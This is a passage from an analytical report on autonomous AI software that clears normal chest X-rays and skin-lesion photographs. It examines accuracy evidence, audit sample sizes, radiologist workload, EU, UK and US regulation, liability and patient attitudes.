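All three programs missed about one abnormality per 1,000 cleared films, but the one in India missed a third of all abnormal films and the one in Moscow missed hardly any. As with cleared mammograms, a low rate of misses among cleared films is weak evidence that a program detects abnormalities well when disease is rare. Clearing films at random would have missed only three abnormalities per 1,000 cleared films in India, but 15 in the Emirates.

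Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed all three sets of counts from published accuracy figures, so the counts warrant caution. The Indian result looks odd because it implies four false alarms in a million films and an abnormality in only one film in 330 (0.3%), whereas the review elsewhere puts the usual prevalence at 1 to 20%.

The Moscow result is even stranger because it has no false alarms. That would mean all 260,058 films the software passed on were abnormal, even though they came from people having preventive checks. Most likely, the researchers counted a film as abnormal because the software had passed it on. In that case, the 100% specificity is true by definition, and the number of abnormal films is far too high.

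Sensitivity then depends on how many films were really abnormal. With 290 misses, it would be 99.7% if 20% of films were abnormal, the top of the review's usual range, and 95% if 1% were. The 290 misses among 315,491 cleared films are the more useful result, provided somebody read those films carefully.

Vasilev and colleagues list radiologists' reports as the reference standard across the 11 studies. The Emirates figures have the same gap as the NHS trial, and possibly a larger one, because people miss the most when they read thousands of mostly normal films, as radiologists screening healthy migrants do. The review also found that the Indian study had not applied the same reference standard to every film. In all three countries, the sensitivity measures agreement with radiologists, and it would fall if a careful second reading found abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist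 had missed.

Vasilev and two others worked on both the review and the Moscow study. The review rated the Moscow study at low risk of bias and the Emirates and Indian studies at high risk. It treats the Moscow clearing rate of 54.8% as a benchmark for what other services can expect. It also estimates the sensitivity of such software in the general population at 99.9%, although the three general-population studies found 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7%.

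This doesn't show that the Moscow figures are wrong, but it is a reason to give less weight to the review's conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical use. The review also rates the certainty of its own evidence as low, and its pooled specificity of 94.8% has a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%.

The Moscow study is the only one of the 11 that calculated costs, and it found a saving of 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent programs examine each film and a radiologist read it if either program finds something. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. It would eliminate them only if the two programs never both missed a significant finding on the same film. In the NHS trial, most of the missed findings were subtle or lay behind other structures, which would make them hard for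 any program to detect.

### Harder lists

Automatically clearing normal films removes the easiest ones from radiologists' workload. Nash and colleagues worry that this would leave them with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle cases, which could tire them and lead to more mistakes. The time saved would also be less than proportional to the number of films cleared. In the chest X-ray experiments on expectation, readers who believed that most films were abnormal spent about twice as long on the normal ones.

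A second concern, raised by Nash and colleagues, is that radiologists who see only abnormal films could lose their sense of how much healthy chests vary and change their threshold for calling something disease.

The trial figures suggest that this risk is small at the clearing rates hospitals could reach today.

| | Abnormal share of all films | Abnormal share of the radiologists' list |
|---|---|---|
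| Danish hospitals, 2020 | 72% | 78% |
| NHS silent trial | 47% | 57% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 5.1% |

In the NHS hospitals, more than four in ten of the films left for radiologists would still be normal. The Emirates software cleared over 70% of films and still left radiologists with 19 normal films for each abnormal one. Radiologists' calibration would become a serious problem only if software cleared nearly all normal films.

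The normal films that remain are unusual, though, because the software flagged something in them, such as an odd rib or a shadow where two vessels cross. A radiologist who saw no other normal films might come to think of these as typical or start to find them suspicious. Nash and colleagues also expect the software's false alarms to influence readers and lead to unnecessary tests. Hiding the software's marks would help only partly, because readers would still know that the software had not cleared the films on their list.

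Trainees have more to lose, because the plain normal films that the software would take are also the ones on which a beginner learns what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues write that confidently calling a film normal is a critical skill, which some consider harder than spotting disease. A radiologist at Šeškinės took the opposite view, saying that healthy films had "no educational value", which may be true for someone who has already read thousands of them. In Leiden, residents read many of the chest X-rays at night and on weekends, often with little senior help. The hospital considers it a benefit that they would have fewer films to read, and for a tired resident on a night shift it probably is.

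Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, and lists that keep a mixture of cases or include some randomly chosen cleared films. For trainees, they propose teaching lists with selected normal films, or having trainees write a second report on films that the software has cleared. The second idea is simpler to arrange, because it uses films the hospital already has and gives the trainee a result to compare with. But the trainee would know that the software had found nothing, which makes the exercise much easier. To avoid this, hospitals could mix in some films that the software had passed on to a radiologist.

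### Auditing the cleared films

Hospitals usually check their radiologists' work by looking at cases where a later reading contradicts the report. They can't do this for cleared films that nobody reads. Waiting for doctors to report harm would reveal little, since they seldom report problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the films the software has called normal.

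The number of films needed depends on how rare a miss must be. If a proportion p of cleared films contain a missed finding, the chance that n randomly chosen films contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard asks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 300 films finds no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 films with no misses.

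Even a good program would often fail that test. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, an audit of 3,000 films would contain 1.5 misses on average, and it would have none only 22% of the time. At Annalise's rate of 0.25%, it would contain seven or eight. A larger audit could pass with a few misses, but to have a four-in-five chance of showing that a program with a true rate of 0.05% is below 0.1%, a hospital would need to re-read about 19,000 films, more than the five NHS sites would have cleared in a year.

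Few hospitals could manage this alone. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and ChestLink would clear between 3,450 and 4,600 of them. If the hospital re-read a tenth of those, as England does with normal eye photographs, it would need more than six years to reach 3,000 re-reads. Re-reading 3,000 in the first year would cancel at least 65% of the readings saved. By the Oxipit figures, the Kaunas polyclinic could clear about 28,600 a year, so re-reading a tenth would take it to 3,000 in a little over a year. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their audits, and all audits would have to start again after a major software update.

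The formula assumes that the re-reader notices every missed finding. If she notices only 70%, a clean audit needs about 4,300 films instead of 3,000. She could easily do worse than usual, because few of the films that software has cleared are abnormal, and she knows it. A hospital can avoid some of this by mixing the unlabeled audit films into the ordinary worklist, so that the radiologist doesn't know which films the software has called normal. The same films would also serve as the random normal cases that Nash and colleagues want for keeping radiologists calibrated.

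Re-reading an X-ray cannot find a tumour that is invisible on the film or that every reader overlooks. To detect these misses, the hospital would have to count how many patients cleared by the AI later turn out to have lung cancer, and compare that with the number among patients whose normal report came from a radiologist.

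## What the law allows in the EU, the UK and the US

A hospital may have no legal right to let software clear chest X-rays, even if the program is accurate and the audit is sound. Certification allows the manufacturer to sell a device for a stated purpose. Other rules, such as those on radiation, data protection and payment, determine whether a hospital may act on the output without involving a doctor. As a result, there can be almost nowhere to use a program on its own, even if it is certified for that.

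### A European certificate to report alone

Manufacturers need a CE mark to sell medical software in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do. The software is class IIa by default, class IIb if an error could lead to a serious decline in health or to surgery, and class III if an error could cause death or irreversible damage. In all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to assess devices) checks the manufacturer's quality system, technical file and clinical evidence. The manufacturer must keep collecting safety data once the product is in use.

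ChestLink's 2022 certificate is class IIb. It covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting" and is valid in 32 European countries, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. The class is a little surprising because a missed lung cancer can be fatal, which seems to point to class III, but the classification rule leaves some room for judgement about how directly a wrong result leads to harm.

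Oxipit announced the certificate in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, where it said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 films in supervised pilots without making any clinically relevant errors. That is hard to believe. According to MedImaging International's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022), ChestLink could automate 15 to 40% of reporting, which would be at least 75,000 of those films. At the miss rate in the later comparison with UK reports, the pilots should have produced more than 100 significant errors. The pilot hospitals may have had healthier patients or a narrower definition of error.

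The certificate does not override national rules. A 2013 EU directive on radiation protection requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for every medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the result. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled to the role under national law. Each member state has written the directive into its own law, and payment rules add further conditions. This helps explain why a radiologist still signs ChestLink's reports at the Šeškinės polyclinic, and why a physician must validate each result in Leiden.

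The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in any medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. ChestLink is one such device. The manufacturer must manage risks, document its training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act scales oversight to the risk and to how independently the system works, so oversight need not mean that a person looks at every case. ChestLink already provides daily summaries of what it has reported, and these might partly satisfy the oversight requirement, especially alongside random audits.

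These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Radiation law in the UK

In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, require every imaging study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. Nash and colleagues conclude that the law prohibits autonomous reporting of chest X-rays because a human operator must sign the final report. The NHS's official guidance for England, *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, also allows only trained human operators to be responsible for the clinical evaluation of a radiation exposure. AI may support their decisions but not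 replace them.

The person does not have to be a radiologist, and trained radiographers already report many chest X-rays. The rule also allows most kinds of pre-screening. A hospital can reorder its worklist, label films as probably normal or use one reader instead of two, because somebody still evaluates every image. Radiation law would allow a British breast screening service to copy the Swedish arrangement but not the one tested in Córdoba.

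It is less clear how little a person can do and still count as having evaluated the film. For example, software might draft 200 normal reports and a radiologist might sign each one in a few seconds. Under a Royal College of Radiologists guideline, a named human author should verify any AI-generated content, which rules out signing without looking. But the experiments on silent automation suggest that a quick look at films already marked normal would catch only some of the abnormalities the software missed. A hospital could have a legally responsible person on every report and still protect patients little better than if the software had reported alone.

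Nash and colleagues want regulators, clinicians, patients and companies to agree on safety thresholds that would justify amending the regulations. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but accepts that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants regulators to require stronger evidence for more autonomous tools.

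IR(ME)R applies only to ionising radiation, which includes X-rays, CT and mammography. It does not cover retinal photographs, cell slides, ultrasound or MRI. Scotland's eye screening programme and England's dermatology services could therefore let software clear patients without any change to the radiation rules.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, sorts photographs of suspicious skin lesions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, sets out how services use DERM. After a GP refers a patient for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. If DERM suspects cancer or precancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign,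 the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on when to come back, and no dermatologist has to review the case.

DERM has a class III certificate, the strictest class. Its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, describes it as authorised to make decisions on skin cancer without oversight (*Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*). The company's chief executive, Neil Daly, calls it the only AI that the NHS can deploy autonomously with its core funding (*NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*). That can only be true of England, because Scotland's eye screening software has cleared patients since 2012.

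In company data from NHS services, DERM found 97% of all skin cancers and 95% of melanomas. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version and had a final outcome that the company could use. In one study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In another, DERM found 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient.

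NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. This is weak reassurance because neither study tested for equivalence. In the first study, the interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the software could be missing as many as 15% of cancers.

The harm to patients depends on how many DERM clears. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for the software, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles. In the company's economic model, DERM correctly clears 42% of the lesions that are not cancer. If it detects 95% of cancers, 1,000 referrals with one lesion each would lead to roughly these results:

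| | DERM alone | DERM with a second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged from the urgent pathway | 298 | 150–180 |
| Cancers among them | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The figure of 298 is consistent with NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, which estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. The second column uses two findings that NICE reports. At two NHS trusts, the second reader overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges that DERM had recommended, and a separate evaluation suggested that human review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%.

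On these numbers, the second reader catches one or two more cancers per 1,000 referrals and sends around 100 patients back into the pathway for each extra cancer found. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second reading by its own dermatologist, so reviewing all 298 would cost about £5,000, not including the extra appointments. The reviewers' caution might be justified for other reasons, but it removes up to half of the saving the NHS wants from the software.

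### How NICE came to recommend it

In a draft from August 2024, NICE advised against using DERM in the NHS until there was more research (NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024)). The final guidance of May 2025 allows its use for three years while the company collects evidence. The change followed a complaint about procedure. A resolution panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which weighs likely benefits against risks that services can manage, and that following it would have led to a recommendation. The sensitivity figures had not improved, so the guidance is best read as permission to find out whether the software works in routine use.

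The permission requires services to monitor DERM's performance and a health professional to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. In the two comparison studies, only 0% and 1% of people had black skin. More recent company data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. NHS England suggests that new sites consider starting with a second reader for all patients and moving to autonomous use once staff are confident in how they run the service. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

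Dermatologists advising NICE also worried about the conditions DERM does not look for, since it recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of precancer. A patient with a painful inflammatory condition could leave the urgent pathway undiagnosed and join the slower queue for routine dermatology, which might then grow. NICE found it unclear whether DERM would free up dermatologists' time overall.

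British law therefore allows software to clear patients with skin lesions, where its miss rate is probably higher than it would be with chest X-rays. On the figures above, between one in 130 and one in 220 of the patients DERM discharges would have a skin cancer, depending on whether its sensitivity is 95% or 97%. In the NHS's silent trial, Annalise missed a significant finding in about one in 400 of the films it would have cleared. The comparison is rough, because many skin cancers are slow-growing basal cell carcinomas that seldom kill, and patients can watch a mole for changes but can't do the same with a lung. Even so, the law treats the two differently because of the type of image, and nobody designed that distinction to reflect the risk of a miss.

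### Decisions made solely by software

Data-protection law applies to every type of image. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after Brexit, limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Nash and colleagues consider a clinical diagnosis to be such a decision, and conclude that hospitals would have to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the article, relaxing it for most decisions but keeping strict conditions for those based on sensitive data, including health records.

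Reordering a worklist is unlikely to fall under these limits, because a person still makes the diagnosis. Letting the AI clear a case probably does, even if a radiologist signs the reports in a batch without reading them, because the human involvement has to be meaningful.

An opt-out also reduces the saving, because the hospital needs a separate process for patients who opt out and has to know their choice before the software issues a report. If a quarter of patients had opted out in the silent trial, Annalise would have cleared 15% of films instead of 20%.

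NHS England recommends that services using DERM get a patient's informed consent before the software analyses their photographs, and it supplies a template form. Getting consent is easier in a skin clinic, where staff are already taking pictures of one lesion, than in a busy X-ray department.

### The US triage class

The FDA created a class for triage software in 2018, when it authorised a program from Viz.ai that alerts specialists to a possible stroke. The class covers the emergency-scan products that move flagged cases forward. The software must leave every case in the queue and must not mark a location on the original image. Ordinary care must remain "the default option for all cases".

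Manufacturers have to show that the software provides effective triage, for example by showing that clinicians review the prioritised images sooner. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces in full, does not require them to measure how much longer the other patients wait.

Software that finds and describes abnormalities belongs to a separate class, which US federal regulations (eCFR) describe as "not intended as a replacement for a complete clinician's review". Neither class allows a program to close a normal case.

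Most radiology software reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A program that closes normal X-rays appears to have no such equivalent. Its manufacturer would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new device class, as the maker of the 2018 eye device did, or apply for full premarket approval, as NeoPath did for AutoPap.

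Mammography has an additional barrier because the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. The requirement is in the statute, so Congress would have to change the law to remove it, and the FDA could not do so by clearing a product. The FDA's rules under the Act also require each physician to have interpreted at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. If a physician reads 2,000 in that time and software filtered out 60% of them, she would be left with 800 and would no longer qualify.

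### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind Annalise. It asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review when the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar type. Under the proposal, as Carey describes it in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with one cleared triage product could launch others without 510(k) review. A clearance for any of the three detection and diagnosis types would cover all three. In return, companies would have to monitor their products after launch, train users and be open about performance.

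Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that US regulation holds back tools that other countries already use. It says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

Granting the petition would have made it much easier to launch software that changes how people read images. It would not have let software clear cases, because the existing requirements for each class would have stayed in force, along with the definitions that require a person to read every image.

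RSNA opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful, although it recognised the problems that the petition described. The American College of Radiology (ACR) warned that some companies might interpret the exemption loosely and that those with less regulatory experience might misjudge when it applied (Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). In its letter, the ACR also discussed accrediting radiology practices for how they manage AI, which would put some of the checks in the hospital.

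The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, in the agency's view, a past clearance does not show that a manufacturer will test its next product properly. The FDA had looked at all the clearances under one product code over several years and found that it had put every application on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

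The petition had also argued that radiologists would notice if a product changed for the worse, since they see the images too. The FDA rejected this because a reader often does not know a patient's true condition when the software gives its output. In screening, a radiologist may not be able to tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This objection would be stronger for software that clears cases, because no reader would see the images at all. The FDA suggested that companies instead get its agreement in advance on which changes they may make without a new application.

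### Where software may close a case

The rules and products now in place lead to these results:

| Images | Product certified to clear cases | May software close a case with no human reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, EU | ChestLink | Depends on national rules, and hospitals usually keep a doctor's check |
| Chest X-rays, UK | ChestLink (European certificate) | No |
| Skin lesions, England | DERM | Yes, with consent, except for people with black or brown skin |
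| Retinal photographs, US | LumineticsCore | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, US | Apparently none | No |
| Mammograms, US | None | No |

In radiology, ChestLink seems to be the only program certified to replace human reading of normal images, but its certificate has little effect in countries where a person must still evaluate the image or sign the report. Sectra's purchase of Oxipit may bring ChestLink to more hospitals, but those hospitals will face the same national rules.

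### Who pays for a missed case

There is no established framework for deciding who is responsible when software clears a chest X-ray that shows a tumour and no radiologist reads it. If a radiologist had missed the tumour, a court could ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. The instructions for radiology software usually make the health professional who uses it responsible for every decision, but Nash and colleagues point out that this is difficult to apply when no professional was involved. Some people hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital.

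In the UK the patient would probably sue the NHS trust for negligence. The argument would then be about whether the hospital used the program on the right patients, set a sensible threshold and audited the cleared films. A hospital that did all of this might have acted reasonably even though the patient was harmed. It could also argue that a person might have missed the tumour. That defence would have some force for cancers like those cleared in Córdoba, most of which only one of the two standard readers had noticed.

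The manufacturer also has a defence. If it advertises a sensitivity of 97% and the program finds 97% of abnormal films, a patient whose abnormal film was missed may struggle to show that the product is defective. Such patients could be left with a serious injury and nobody clearly at fault. A compensation scheme funded by manufacturers or hospitals would help them more directly than a long dispute over fault.

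A new EU directive on product liability will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured patient will be able to claim from the software's maker without proving negligence, though she will still have to show a defect. In the US, the Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that full premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many state-law claims about a device's safety. If software that clears X-rays had this approval, an injured patient might be able to sue only the hospital or a doctor.

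The Royal College of Radiologists reports that its members regularly cite liability as a major concern and have little case law to guide them. Some members think that part of the responsibility will always lie with a clinician. Other proposals divide it between the manufacturer and the hospital, or between the manufacturer and the government, or give all of it to the manufacturer when the software works alone. The College wants a national discussion to settle who is responsible and whether a doctor could one day be negligent for not using AI. A company can also accept liability by contract, as the maker of LumineticsCore has done for the product's results.

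### What patients say

Patients seem much less keen on software working alone than on software helping a doctor. Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of people supported AI in radiology and only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. The 5% figure is less certain, because the College's position paper confirms only the 80%, on condition that there is enough clinical oversight, and Nash and colleagues' reference is a 2023 article in an American journal. The direction is still believable. *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS*, a Clinical Services Journal article about a survey for the College, reports that the public was extremely sceptical about AI replacing doctors and that people familiar with AI accepted it more readily.

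People who have used such a service are more positive. The 21 patients whom evaluators interviewed after they were offered DERM were highly satisfied, mainly because the assessment was quick. Some said human review was still an important reason for accepting it. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face appointment. They also thought that people cleared by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP, which would use up some of the time saved.

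An independent commission set up by the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), heard similar views from more than 12,000 people. Almost three-quarters of the 761 responses to its call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). Respondents wanted humans to keep responsibility for clinical judgement but were split on liability (the Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare*).

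The commission published its recommendations in September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants new AI models to start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their results. Regulators would monitor the models for as long as they were in use, and the public could look up safety incidents. The government has not yet responded. Staged authorisation would suit software that clears X-rays, since a hospital could compare the software's results with a radiologist's before anyone relied on them. But it would change only how the MHRA authorises devices. Unless ministers also amended the radiation regulations, a person would still have to sign each report, even if the program had passed every stage.
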